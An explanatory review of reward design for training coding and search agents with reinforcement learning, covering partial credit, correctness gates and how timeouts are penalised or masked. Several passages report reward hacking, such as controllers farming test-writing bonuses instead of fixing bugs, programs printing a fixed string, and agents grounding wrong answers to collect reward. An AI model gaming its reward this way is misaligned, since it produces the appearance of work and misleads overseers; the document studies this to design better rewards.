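In a 2026 student project at Stanford, partial credit caused an agent's performance to collapse. The students wanted an agent to check its own work while repairing short Python programs. They left the language model unchanged and trained a tiny controller, with 6,729 weights, to choose the model's next move from eight options, such as editing the code, writing a new test, running the tests or finishing. The controller could make at most 20 moves. It earned a reward of 1 if it chose to finish while all the tests passed.

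One version of the reward added eight smaller bonuses and penalties to encourage checking. These included bonuses of 0.02 for running the tests after an edit, 0.05 for each failing test fixed, 0.05 for writing a valid new test, and 0.10 if the new test caught a bug, as well as a 0.05 penalty for finishing without testing. The students trained five controllers with this reward, each from a different random seed, and all five ended up solving none of the 29 held-out problems.

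The controllers had learned to collect bonuses instead of finishing. They ran the tests on 31% of moves, compared with 8% under a reward that only penalized computation, and chose to finish on 4%, down from 19%. The average attempt grew from 5.2 moves to 14.5. If the two bonuses for new tests add together, seven tests that each catch the bug earn 1.05, more than the reward for finishing. Fixing the bug would end those bonuses. The bonus for fixing a test also had no matching penalty for breaking one, so it had the same flaw as the cyclist's bonus for moving forward.

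Four of the five controllers had solved 80% to 90% of a smaller set of test problems early in training, before they collapsed. The students had already closed one loophole by rewarding only the first test run after each edit, but other bonuses remained. With a correctness gate, which scales secondary rewards by how correct the answer is, the controllers would have received no reward without a working program.

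The study's small scale limits what it can show about larger agents. Each controller trained for only about 4,000 moves, and the students tested one set of bonuses and didn't try removing them one at a time. The task also left little room for improvement, since the unchanged language model solved 79% of the problems in a single attempt, slightly more than the best controller. But the loophole comes from the sizes of the rewards, so a more capable agent could find it too.

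### All the tests or a fraction of them?

For code, the obvious partial credit is the fraction of tests a program passes. Most direct comparisons between this reward and an all-or-nothing one come from competitive programming, where a model writes one complete program instead of acting in steps.

Early results on partial credit conflicted. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports a score of 61.0 on LiveCodeBench, a standard set of programming problems, with the fraction reward and 59.2 with the all-or-nothing one. The French company Mistral found the opposite when it trained its reasoning model. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the fraction reward cut the amount of data discarded for lack of varied scores to a third, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench after 250 steps.

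Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough comparison in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models for 768 steps each, with 16 answers per problem, and varied only the reward. The table shows the share of problems solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model and method | One attempt: all-or-nothing | One attempt: fraction | 16 attempts: all-or-nothing | 16 attempts: fraction |
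|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

On single attempts, the fraction reward and the all-or-nothing reward scored nearly the same, except on Qwen3-4B, where the fraction reward did worse. Over 16 attempts, the fraction reward was about two points behind in every comparison. With GRPO on the DeepSeek model, it sped up early learning, but the all-or-nothing reward caught up. Switching from the fraction reward to the all-or-nothing reward after the first third of training didn't help much either, and gave 40.6% on one attempt and 57.8% on 16.

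Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% had at least three distinct values, so the problem wasn't a lack of varied scores. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the updates pointed in a useful direction. They took 392 problems on which every answer in a group had failed, made one small update using the fraction reward, and measured whether a known correct solution had become more likely. The update barely raised that solution's probability, but the same kind of update clearly raised it when they added a correct answer to the group.

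In one of their examples, the task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others. A brute-force program multiplies all the numbers together and divides by each one. It passes 84% of the tests but runs out of time when the numbers get too large. Another program uses the right method but fails every test because of a small logical error. The fraction reward reinforces the first program and discourages the second, although the second is much closer to a solution.

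Li and colleagues then had a language model sort the failed answers into those that needed a small repair and those that took a wrong approach. In 57.4% of the 392 problems, at least one answer with a wrong approach had a positive advantage while a repairable answer had a negative one. This figure depends on the language model's judgement, but it is consistent with the weak updates.

Easy tests also distort the fraction. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted a test as easy if over 80% of an untrained 8-billion-parameter model's answers passed it. For 53% of the problems in the paper's training collection, more than nine tenths of the tests were easy. A program can therefore score well on these problems without passing any of the harder tests.

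Their remedy gives less weight to tests when many others are similarly difficult, and more to tests that few answers pass. It also keeps a separate reward for passing every test. Its largest gain over other rewards, among many comparisons, was 8.8 points. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) combines partial credit with newly written, tougher tests and reports a gain of about three points over three other sets of tests. That gain is for the whole method, and better tests could also help an all-or-nothing reward.

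Small partial credit isn't safe if it takes no skill to earn. In *Agnostics* (2025), a model learning the programming language Lua got 0.2 for any program that ran without an error but gave a wrong output. It often wrote programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". A serious attempt could also earn the 0.2, but it might crash and earn nothing. If serious attempts crash 40% of the time, printing a fixed string earns more on average on problems hard enough that those attempts succeed less than 10% of the time.

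### When a coding agent earns most by changing nothing

Coding agents that repair real projects face a stronger form of this trade-off, because most of a project's tests pass before the agent does anything. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter agent on such repairs. When the reward was simply the fraction of tests passed, performance collapsed within the first 50 steps.

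In one study, the average penalty for a patch that broke something was 3.71 times the average reward for a patch that made progress. If an edit can only help or harm by these average amounts, it raises expected reward only when it has more than about a 79% chance of helping. As a result, 58.3% of the positive advantages went to patches that left the fraction of passing tests unchanged.

CodeLift, the proposed alternative, first merges tests that pass and fail on the same patches, so that a hundred near-duplicates count once. It then weights each merged test by the share of distinct patches that fail it, so tests that every patch passes get no weight. The table applies this to an invented task with 98 tests that already pass and two new ones. The advantages shown are calculated before any normalisation.

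| Patch | Fraction of tests | Advantage | CodeLift score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0.98 | +0.01 | 0.25 | −0.38 |
| Passes one new test | 0.99 | +0.02 | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| Passes both new tests | 1.00 | +0.03 | 1.00 | +0.38 |
| Passes both, breaks ten old tests | 0.90 | −0.07 | 0.75 | +0.13 |

Under the fraction reward, training encourages the agent to change nothing. CodeLift reverses this, but it also gives a positive advantage to the patch that breaks ten old tests, because the ten tests fail together and count as one. In the real training run, the average loss for breaking something was 1.08 times the average gain for progress, which lowers the chance of success a risky edit needs to about 52%.

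CodeLift also reduces the harm from losing progress. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, the software saves the state of the code and later scores it the same way as the final patch. If the agent improves the code and then breaks it, the earlier actions get credit for the improvement, and the loss counts only against the later ones.

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 38.3% of tasks when trained with CodeLift and 34.6% when trained with the all-or-nothing reward. Of that 3.7-point gain, 1.2 points came from reweighting the tests and 2.5 from scoring the saved states. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, nearly all of the 3.6-point gain came from the reweighting. Each reward had only one training seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

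Xu and colleagues prevented the collapse with a simpler correction, the harmonic mean of the pass rates on old and new tests, which gives 0 to a patch that passes no new test. The agent trained with this reward scored 34.5% on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as with the all-or-nothing reward. In *WEAVE*, however, rewarding the fraction of target tests passed worked better than an all-or-nothing reward. Each task there combined several related changes, so passing some of the tests was more likely to mean that the agent had finished part of the work.

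## A search agent with a five-part reward: plateau, hacking and repair

Besides rewarding partial results, a designer can reward how an agent works, such as basing its answer on what it found or not repeating a search. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent trained this way. Its reward rose while its answers got worse, and Verma fixed this by rewarding good behaviour only when the answer was at least partly right. The same book contains the coding-agent log mentioned earlier.

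The search agent is Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that answers factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Some questions need a single fact, and others, called multi-hop questions, need several linked searches, such as finding who directed a film and then where that person was born. The goal was to beat Search-R1, a published 3-billion-parameter search agent trained only on whether its final answer exactly matched the reference answer.

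### A plateau that was partly a turn limit

Verma first rewarded the agent only for correct answers. The agent improved until around step 2,000 and then levelled off below Search-R1. Verma gives two reasons. First, the reward gave no guidance on when to search again or how to improve a query, so training strengthened habits the model already had, including answering from memory. Second, in many groups every attempt received the same reward, so the reward gave no signal about which attempts were better.

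To reduce the ties, Verma replaced the right-or-wrong reward with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the agent gave). Verma also removed the division by the standard deviation, corrected a bias towards long answers, and used dynamic sampling to replace unanimous groups. Training stopped collapsing and the plateau rose somewhat, but the agent still answered from memory when it should have searched, or searched and ignored the results.

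Raising the turn limit to four produced a bigger gain, about 15 percentage points on multi-hop questions. Under the old limit, the agent had too few turns to finish questions that needed two or three searches. Verma concludes that the agent already had the skill and was being cut off. That probably explains much of the gain, but training resumed under the new limit, so the agent may also have learned to use the extra turns. Testing the old weights with the new limit would separate the two effects.

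Verma also rewrote the search tool's description in the agent's instructions and trained from step 2,000 to 2,650. Accuracy reached 61.1% on TriviaQA and 33.3% on Natural Questions, two standard question sets, although the training score barely moved. In a later test of several wordings without any training, the best one added only about 1 point on average, so the new wording alone probably accounts for little of the improvement in the resumed run.

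### Five components in one sum

An agent that happens to remember the answers can be as accurate as one that searches, but it will fail on unfamiliar questions. Verma therefore combined five reward components to train the agent to search well.

| Component | Effect on reward | What the program checks | Problem it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (F1) | Adds 0 to 1 | Words shared with the reference answer | Wrong answers |
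| Grounding | Adds | Whether the answer's words appear in the retrieved passages | Answering from memory |
| Cost | Subtracts | Number of tool calls or turns | Too many searches |
| Redundancy | Subtracts | Similar or duplicate queries | Repeated searches |
| Action penalty | Subtracts | Malformed tool calls | Calls the software can't read |

The first version of the reward was a weighted sum:

reward = F1 + w_g × grounding − w_c × cost − w_r × redundancy − w_a × action penalty

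Each w is a weight that the designer chooses. Everything after F1 is the auxiliary reward, which can be positive or negative.

This sum is weak because the auxiliary reward doesn't depend on the answer being right. Suppose the agent retrieves a passage about the wrong person and copies a name from it. The answer is wrong, but it still earns the grounding reward because the name appears in the passage.

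### The reward rose and accuracy fell

At step 500 the training score was rising, and the agent's answers matched the reference exactly on an average of 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 the training score was about 0.50, but the average share of exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Grounding was about 88%, and the agent made about one search per question. At step 1,302 training collapsed as answers reached the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

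Verma's explanation is that the agent hacked the reward by learning to search a lot and produce answers that looked well supported, because this was easier than being right. The high grounding score fits this explanation, but one search per question isn't a lot. The cost penalty may have mattered more than Verma suggests.

Suppose an agent that searches once gets 25% of hard questions right, and a second search raises this to 30% but adds a penalty of 0.1. If right answers have an F1 of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.25 with one search and 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 with two. Training on the sum will teach the agent to stop after one search, even though the second makes it more accurate, because the penalty is larger than the 0.05 gain in average F1.

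The fall in accuracy could also be due to chance. Verma's early tests used about 36 questions from each dataset. If these figures come from such tests and cover the six datasets in Verma's final comparison, the 6.9-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, or somewhat less if both tests used the same questions.

The second collapse is good evidence that a short length limit wasn't the only problem. It doesn't prove that the weighted sum caused the collapse, because Verma changed the length limit but not the reward.

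### Rewarding behaviour only when the answer is right

Verma's repair was a correctness gate, which multiplies the auxiliary reward by a number that depends on F1:

reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × auxiliary

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1. The multiplier F1 × sigmoid(F1) is therefore 0 for an entirely wrong answer, 0.31 at F1 = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The multiplier has no trainable weights.

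The table compares the two rewards on five invented rollouts.

| Rollout | F1 | Auxiliary | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, good behaviour | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Half-right answer, neutral behaviour | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half-right answer, good behaviour | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.69 |
| Right answer, bad behaviour | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| Wrong answer, bad behaviour | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

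The weighted sum gives the well-behaved wrong answer 0.6 and the half-right one 0.5. The gate reverses the order, giving the wrong answer 0 and the half-right one 0.5. But even with the gate, a half-right answer with good behaviour earns more (0.69) than a fully right answer with bad behaviour (0.56).

The gate also cancels penalties on wrong answers. The well-behaved and badly behaved wrong answers both get 0, so on a question the agent always gets wrong, repeated searches and malformed calls aren't penalised. But this helps in the earlier example, where the second search is now penalised only when the answer is right. The average reward is 0.25 with one search and 0.30 × (1 − 0.073) = 0.28 with two, so training favours the second search.

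Penalties can still be too large. If they total more than 1.37, a perfect answer earns less than 0 and scores worse than a wrong answer.

If every answer in a group is entirely wrong, the gate gives them all the same reward. Verma acknowledges that a gate can't help an agent that almost never succeeds, and suggests first training it on examples of good answers, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. For long tasks such as filling in web forms, Verma recommends leaving the penalties for malformed calls, unsafe actions and loops outside the gate. The agent can also earn rewards for progress before it finishes the task, but only after a program has confirmed that progress, for example by checking that a field contains the right value, not just that the agent clicked on it.

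A gate also depends on an accurate measure of correctness. If the reference answer is "John Quincy Adams", the answer "John Adams" names a different president but has an F1 of 0.8. That score opens the gate to 0.55, about three quarters of the maximum. The answer "It is Ouagadougou" is correct, but if the reference is just "Ouagadougou", the two extra words reduce its F1 to 0.5.

### Does the gate have to be smooth?

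Verma argues for a smooth gate rather than a hard one, which switches from 0 to 1 at some level of correctness. According to Verma, a hard gate makes the reward jagged, which destabilises training, and gives no signal for an answer that is almost right. A smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable, meaning it has a well-defined slope everywhere.

But the methods in this family never calculate the slope of the reward. In its simplest form, the direction of the update is the average over rollouts of

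advantage × gradient of log(probability of the rollout)

Training here takes the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and the reward enters only through the advantage, as an ordinary number, so agents can learn from a test suite that returns 0 or 1. F1 isn't a smooth function of the weights either, because it scores an answer made of whole words.

This reward still gives almost-right answers more credit than poor ones, because it also adds F1 outside the gate. An answer with an F1 of 0.8 gets a higher reward than one with 0.2, even if the gate is shut for both.

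The better argument for a smooth gate is that it separates partly right answers by their behaviour. Suppose two answers both have an F1 of 0.6, but one has an auxiliary reward of 0.5 and the other has 0. The smooth gate gives them 0.79 and 0.6. A hard gate that opens only at F1 = 1 gives both 0.6, so the update can't favour the better-behaved one. Separating them helps if the auxiliary reward measures something real, but does harm if that reward is mostly noise.

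F1 × sigmoid(F1) is always within 0.06 of 0.73 × F1, so multiplying the auxiliary reward by F1 alone, with slightly smaller weights, would give almost the same reward.

Verma's main claim about the gate doesn't depend on an argument about slopes. All entirely wrong answers get the same reward, so training can't favour one over another for its behaviour.

### Which parts of the reward mattered?

Verma tested the design by removing or changing one part at a time. One part, Clip-Cov, changes the update rather than the reward. As training raises the probability of an agent's most likely choices, the agent explores less. To counter this, Clip-Cov identifies tokens that have both a high probability and a large advantage, and leaves about 0.02% of them out of the update.

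| Change | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | Finished; stopped near step 600 | Collapsed, with excessive tool calls |
| Weighted sum instead of the gate | Finished | Kept training, but with worse results |
| Gate without Clip-Cov | Finished | Kept training, but accuracy swung and multi-hop results worsened |
| Constant gate | Finished | Worst of the four, according to Verma |
| No grounding | Ran out of memory near step 618 | Suggests grounding matters |
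| No cost penalty | Paused near step 250 | No conclusion |
| No redundancy penalty | Queued | No result |

Training with the weighted sum did not collapse this time, so the sum alone can't explain the earlier collapse. Clip-Cov, which the earlier run probably lacked, may have made the difference. Verma interprets the ablations as showing that the gate improves the quality of training, not that it is needed to prevent collapse.

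The constant gate also raises doubt about Verma's claim that the problem lies in the structure of the reward and that changing the weights can't fix it. If the gate simply multiplies the auxiliary reward by a fixed number, it is another weighted sum with different weights, and two weighted sums gave noticeably different results. None of the finished tests compares a smooth gate with a hard one.

With F1 as the only reward, the agent searched far more than the questions required, often with nearly identical queries, and its accuracy didn't improve. Verma attributes the excess searching to the missing cost penalty, which is plausible because an extra search occasionally helps and F1 doesn't penalize it. But the test removed all four auxiliary components at once, and the run that removed only the cost penalty never finished.

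Verma also has a broader explanation for the collapse when F1 was the only reward. With a single reward, no other gradient remains once that reward's gradient fades, whereas several rewards provide gradients in different directions that are unlikely to fade together. This reasoning is mathematically sound for a weighted sum, because before normalisation the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. But the gradient from the grounding reward can keep training going without making answers more accurate, as the run with the weighted sum showed. The gate also removes the auxiliary rewards on questions where every answer is entirely wrong, and F1 provides no signal on those questions either. Verma didn't measure the separate gradients, so the collapse could equally have come from the excessive searching.

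### How good was the repaired agent?

The best version combined the gate with Clip-Cov and peaked at step 750. It scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, but that test had only about 36 questions and a margin of error of about 16 points. On 500 questions, it scored 55.6% in one test and 44.0% in another, and its averages over all the datasets were 30.8% and about 23.1%. Verma hasn't resolved the conflict, which may come from differences in the questions, the tool description, answer extraction, the saved weights or the search index. This version scored highest in both larger tests. In the small tests, its accuracy declined after the peak, so the repair didn't make long training runs safe.

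In Verma's main comparison with Search-R1, the 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 28.2% and the smaller Search-R1 agent averaged 33.9%. Verma's agent was 2.4 points ahead on TriviaQA but 25 points behind on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The agent's scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, 61.1% and 33.3%, are identical to those from the run with the new tool description. If they come from that run, they reflect a better description and more training, not the gated reward.

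The ablations also appear to use only one run of each version. Verma calculates that it takes about 16 runs of each version to reliably detect a 5-point difference, and about 99 to detect a 2-point difference.

### Tests by other researchers

The most direct independent test of a correctness gate comes from mathematics. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 105 problems with hints and tested it without them. A language model judged whether each proof was correct and also scored the reasoning from 1 to 5. A wrong proof got 0. A correct one got

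0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, reasoning score / 4)

They compared this hard gate with a soft gate, which gave some reward for good reasoning in wrong proofs, and with a plain weighted sum.

| Reward | Accuracy | Problems solved, out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 21 |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 19 |
| No gate | 39.13% | 18 |

The ranking favours gating, but the best and worst results differ by only three problems, too few to be conclusive. Stronger evidence is that, without a gate, 34.2% of wrong answers had a reasoning score of 3 or more. Since the problems usually state the claim to be proved, a model can copy the conclusion, put plausible but invalid steps before it, and still earn reward if there is no gate.

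The result is only indirect evidence against Verma's smooth gate, because the two gates treat wrong answers differently. The soft gate of Tu and colleagues rewarded proofs that the judge had marked wrong, whereas Verma's gives nothing to an answer with an F1 of 0.

Evidence on F1 alone is mixed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter agent with three different rewards, using three random seeds for each: exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any properly formatted answer. Training on exact match gave the worst results with every seed, even when the agents were scored on exact match. Training on F1 alone did not collapse, so a single reward doesn't inevitably cause the collapse Verma reported. The agents in the two studies differ in size, training questions and method, any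 of which could explain the different outcomes.

Jayadas and colleagues also discuss an earlier study of larger search agents in which training on F1 did cause a collapse. Those agents stopped giving final answers, rather than searching too much. F1 beat exact match in that study only after the researchers added a penalty for not answering. Jayadas and colleagues say nobody yet knows what predicts this failure.

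### Other ways to keep correctness first

Many designers of search agents now use some form of gate, though often without testing it separately. *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that uses tools to judge which of two answers is better, and rewards good tool choices only if the model's verdict is right. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) applies the same condition to rewards for sending several queries at once and for combining the results. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for visual information, multiplies a correctness score of 0 or 1 by a score for the quality of the search. This reward can still distinguish between rollouts that are all right, but if they are all wrong, each one gets 0.

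Gating a penalty needs more care, because some questions require more searching than others. *SAAS* (2026) penalises searches only in rollouts with a fully correct answer. If the question can't be answered without searching, it penalises only the searches beyond the fewest used by any correct rollout in the group, so if that minimum is three, the first three searches aren't penalised.

*Search-G1* (2026) sets its rewards so that a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, however well the agent behaves otherwise. A wrong answer always scores higher than output that the software can't read, so malformed output still scores lower when every answer is wrong. The formula with F1 doesn't guarantee either ranking.

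*SIGHT* (2026) does the opposite of gating for one component, letting an agent earn partial credit for finding useful evidence even if its answer has no words in common with the reference. The agent can then learn from questions it always gets wrong, where a gate would give every rollout 0. As with Verma's weighted sum, the risk is that if the credit for evidence is larger than the reward for a partly right answer, the agent may earn more reward by collecting evidence than by answering.

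Formatting is the strongest case for a reward that doesn't depend on a correct answer, since an agent has to produce readable output before it can be right. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026), an agent searched a database of linked facts and got a reward only for exact matches. By the end of training, none of its 3,531 test outputs had a valid format, and its accuracy was 0. *LexiHorizon* (2026) multiplies its bonus for searching by the correctness of the answer, but adds separate penalties for malformed or repetitive rollouts.

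Even a sensible penalty can reduce accuracy, however. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) trains an agent to find the right documents before training it to answer. Adding a penalty of 0.2 to any rollout with a duplicate or invalid query made the agent's behaviour steadier but lowered its final performance. The penalty seems to have discouraged some searches that would have found the answer.

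## Coding agents that run out of time: penalise, score as failure or ignore

A penalty meant to stop coding agents from wasting time can also stop useful work, as a penalty on repeated queries can for search agents. An attempt at a bug fix ends when the agent submits its changes or reaches a limit on steps, tokens or clock time. If it reaches a limit, developers can give the attempt a negative reward, give it 0 like any other failure, or mask it (leave it out of the update).

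### Zero already discourages timeouts

GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group, so a reward of 0 may be less lenient than it looks. The table shows the advantages in three groups of four rollouts, with standard-deviation normalisation. In the last column, the timeouts don't count towards the group's average either.

| Group | Timeouts get −0.5 | Timeouts get 0 | Timeouts masked |
|---|---|---|---|
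| 2 successes, 2 timeouts | Successes +1, timeouts −1 | Successes +1, timeouts −1 | No signal |
| 1 success, 1 wrong submission, 2 timeouts | Success +1.63, wrong submission 0, timeouts −0.82 | Success +1.73, wrong submission −0.58, timeouts −0.58 | Success +1, wrong submission −1 |
| 2 wrong submissions, 2 timeouts | Wrong submissions +1, timeouts −1 | No signal | No signal |

In the first group, normalisation cancels the effect of the penalty. When some rollouts succeed, a plain 0 already makes the timeouts less likely.

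In the second group, the timeout penalty lowers the average reward to 0, which is what the wrong submission earned, so training no longer discourages that submission. With a penalty of 1 instead of 0.5, the wrong submission would get a positive advantage, even though another rollout had fixed the bug.

The danger is in the third group, which has no successes. Its wrong submissions now get +1, which trains the agent to give up early, as with the step penalty discussed earlier. With normalisation, even a penalty of 0.01 would have an equally strong effect.

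Groups like the third are common on hard tasks, and all the agent learns from them is to avoid the timeout penalty. Hard tasks also tend to need the most time.

Giving −0.5 to every failure, whether or not it timed out, avoids the problem only because it has no effect. After normalisation, rewards of 1 and −0.5 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

### When giving up pays better

Suppose an agent is stuck. It can submit what it has and earn 0, or carry on, which leads to a reward of 1 with probability p and otherwise to a timeout with a reward of −c. Carrying on has the higher expected reward when

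p − (1 − p) × c > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

The chance of success has to be above 9% for c = 0.1, one third for c = 0.5 and 50% for c = 1. As with generous partial credit, an agent whose chance is below the threshold learns to stop and misses the practice it needs.

If carrying on can also end in a wrong submission, the condition becomes p > c × q, where q is the chance of a timeout. When c = 0.5, an agent that times out 40% of the time only needs a success rate above 20%.

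A designer might want this behaviour, because computing time costs money and a user may prefer an agent that gives up on a hopeless task. Golubev and colleagues point out that a success-only reward teaches an agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when a correct solution is unlikely. But early in training, the agent's chances are low because it hasn't learned much yet, so a penalty that is sensible for a finished agent can stop an untrained one from ever becoming good at long tasks.

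Penalties for each step work in a similar way, except that the cost builds up gradually. The step penalty that Golubev and colleagues used subtracts

(steps − 10) / (step limit − 10)

from rollouts of ten steps or more, and it does so for successes as well as failures. A correct fix submitted at step 40, the limit in the first stage of training, therefore earns 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that submits an empty patch within ten steps earns the same. The table shows how likely success has to be for a long attempt to earn more on average than quitting by step 10.

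| Length of the attempt | Limit of 40 steps | Limit of 80 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 50% | 21% |
| 40 steps | 100% | 43% |
| 60 steps | Not possible | 71% |
| 80 steps | Not possible | 100% |

Golubev and colleagues doubled the step limit for the second stage but still started the penalty at step 10, so the penalty for a 40-step rollout fell from 1 to 0.43. This may partly explain why the agent's rollouts grew longer. Even under the steeper penalty of the first stage, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.5% to 35.7%, probably because enough groups contained a success to outweigh the pressure to quit.

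*DAPO* uses a gentler version called soft overlong punishment. Its maths answers could be up to 20,480 tokens long, and the penalty started at 16,384 tokens and grew linearly to −1 at the limit. The first 80% of the allowed length was therefore unpenalised, whereas the coding agent's penalty began a quarter of the way to the limit, and later an eighth of the way. A penalty that starts late still encourages the model to finish, but puts much less pressure on ordinary attempts.

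The conflict between step penalties and early endings is much older than language models. If every step is penalised and failure ends the episode, an agent that is going to fail loses the least reward by failing quickly. One remedy is to penalise a failed attempt for the steps it didn't use as well. With the 40-step limit, every failure would then get −1, while a success would get between 0 and 1 depending on its length. An agent would never score higher by quitting than by continuing to try, and a group of four failures would again produce no signal.

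### Leaving timeouts out of training

Some argue for masking timeouts because a timeout is weak evidence about the quality of the work. *DAPO* masked answers that hit the length limit too, calling this overlong filtering, because penalising them could discourage sound reasoning merely for being long. Adding the filter to plain GRPO raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36.

*DeepSWE* (2025), a joint project of Together AI and the research team Agentica, extended the idea to coding agents. It trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on about 4,500 software tasks with eight rollouts per task. Its "compact filtering" masks any rollout that reaches the maximum context length, the maximum number of steps or 20 minutes of clock time.

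Compact filtering also withholds the reward from some attempts that produce working code. An agent might write a correct patch in its first ten steps and then edit random files until time runs out. If the code still passes the tests at the end, an ordinary outcome reward would reinforce every step, including the random edits. Together AI argues that such habits accumulate until training collapses. When only a deliberate submission can earn a reward, the agent has a reason to test its work and make sure it is finished.

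This is a good argument for requiring a submission, but it doesn't show that masking is better than a reward of 0, because scoring every timeout as a failure would also withhold the accidental reward. The difference is that masking doesn't train on the early steps that produced the correct patch, whereas a 0 makes those steps less likely if other rollouts in the group succeeded.

The team trained a 14-billion-parameter model with and without compact filtering, and reports that the filter prevented or delayed a collapse of the reward. It shows the two runs in a chart but gives no numbers in the text and reports no repeat runs, so the size and reliability of the effect are unclear.

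The team also credits the filter with a change in how the agent reasons. During one training run, the average response got shorter while the number of steps rose, which suggests that the agent was spreading more of its reasoning across steps. But the filter was on throughout that run, and there was no matching run without it, so something else in the training method could have caused the change.

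DeepSWE's result was strong for an open model in mid-2025. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%, averaged over 16 attempts per task, and reached 59% when a separate system chose the best of 16 attempts. However, the training method combined compact filtering with six other changes to GRPO, including the removal of standard-deviation normalisation, so the final score is weak evidence of the filter's effect.

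Golubev and colleagues instead kept timeouts in the update and penalised long rollouts, and their agent improved by a similar amount. A coding agent can therefore improve a great deal with either approach. But the two projects used different models, tasks and limits, so their similar gains don't show that the choice is unimportant.

### Loops that go unpunished

Golubev and colleagues warn against masking timeouts because their long rollouts were often ones in which the agent had got stuck repeating itself. Masking these rollouts removes the examples that would teach the agent to avoid loops, so loops can become more common as training goes on. They don't report a run that measures this, but a masked rollout contributes nothing to the training update and so can't discourage looping, which supports their warning.

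Let s be the agent's overall chance of success and f its chance of finishing before the limit. Among finished rollouts, the success rate is s/f. If the update ignores timeouts and measures each finished rollout against the average of the finished ones, then without normalisation its average direction is

gradient of s − (s/f) × gradient of f

By the quotient rule, this equals f × the gradient of s/f. Training therefore raises the success rate among attempts that finish, but the update does not reward finishing.

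Suppose one version of an agent finishes 90% of its attempts and solves half of those, or 45% of all tasks. Another finishes only 50% and solves 60% of those, or 30% of all tasks. The first is more useful, but training with masked timeouts would favour the second.

Some programs mask the timeout's tokens but still count its reward of 0 in the group's average. This restores part of the training signal. In a group of two successes and two timeouts, each success gets an advantage of +1 instead of 0, though the timeouts still aren't penalised. A report that timeouts were masked is therefore incomplete unless it also states how the average was calculated.

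The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) is from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. The team tried masking at small scale and saw no benefit, so its updates still include rollouts that exceed the maximum length. The report gives no figures for the test. It also cites mixed results from other groups. In one study, masking made short and medium-length reasoning clearer and more accurate but helped little on the longest problems. In another, output length grew too quickly with masking, as expected from the arithmetic above.

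Composer 2 makes the choice of how to treat timeouts less important by letting the agent summarise its work when its context fills up and continue from the summary. Fewer rollouts then hit the length limit. One rollout can include several of these stretches, and the final reward applies to all of them, including the summaries, so training discourages summaries that lose important information. The reward also includes a length penalty, which gives the agent a separate reason to finish.

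Masking fails more visibly when timeouts are common. Verma turned on a recommended setting that ignores any answer cut short by the length limit. Many of the model's answers were long for good reason and regularly reached the limit, so the setting discarded most of the batch. Too few answers were left in each group to differ from one another, and the reward went flat. The loss curve didn't show the cause. To remedy this, Verma raised the length limit so that the good long answers could finish.

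Verma doesn't give the share of answers lost, but a calculation shows how quickly the signal disappears. The table shows how many groups would still contain different rewards if half of all finished answers were correct and each group had eight attempts.

| Attempts that hit the limit | Timeouts masked | Timeouts get 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Half | 80% | 90% |
| Three quarters | 41% | 66% |
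| Nine tenths | 10% | 34% |

Giving timeouts a reward of 0 keeps more groups useful, but many of the reward differences it preserves are between runs that finished and runs that didn't. If the long answers are good, as Verma believed, the model would learn to cut its reasoning short. Neither scoring timeouts as 0 nor masking them can make up for a limit that is too low. Verma advises masking timeouts only when they are unusual, and always checking what share of the batch a setting removes.

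### Discouraging good retries

GRPO gives a whole rollout one advantage, so it can also discourage an agent from recovering from its errors. If a rollout times out while others succeed, a successful retry within it gets the same negative advantage as the mistake it corrected.

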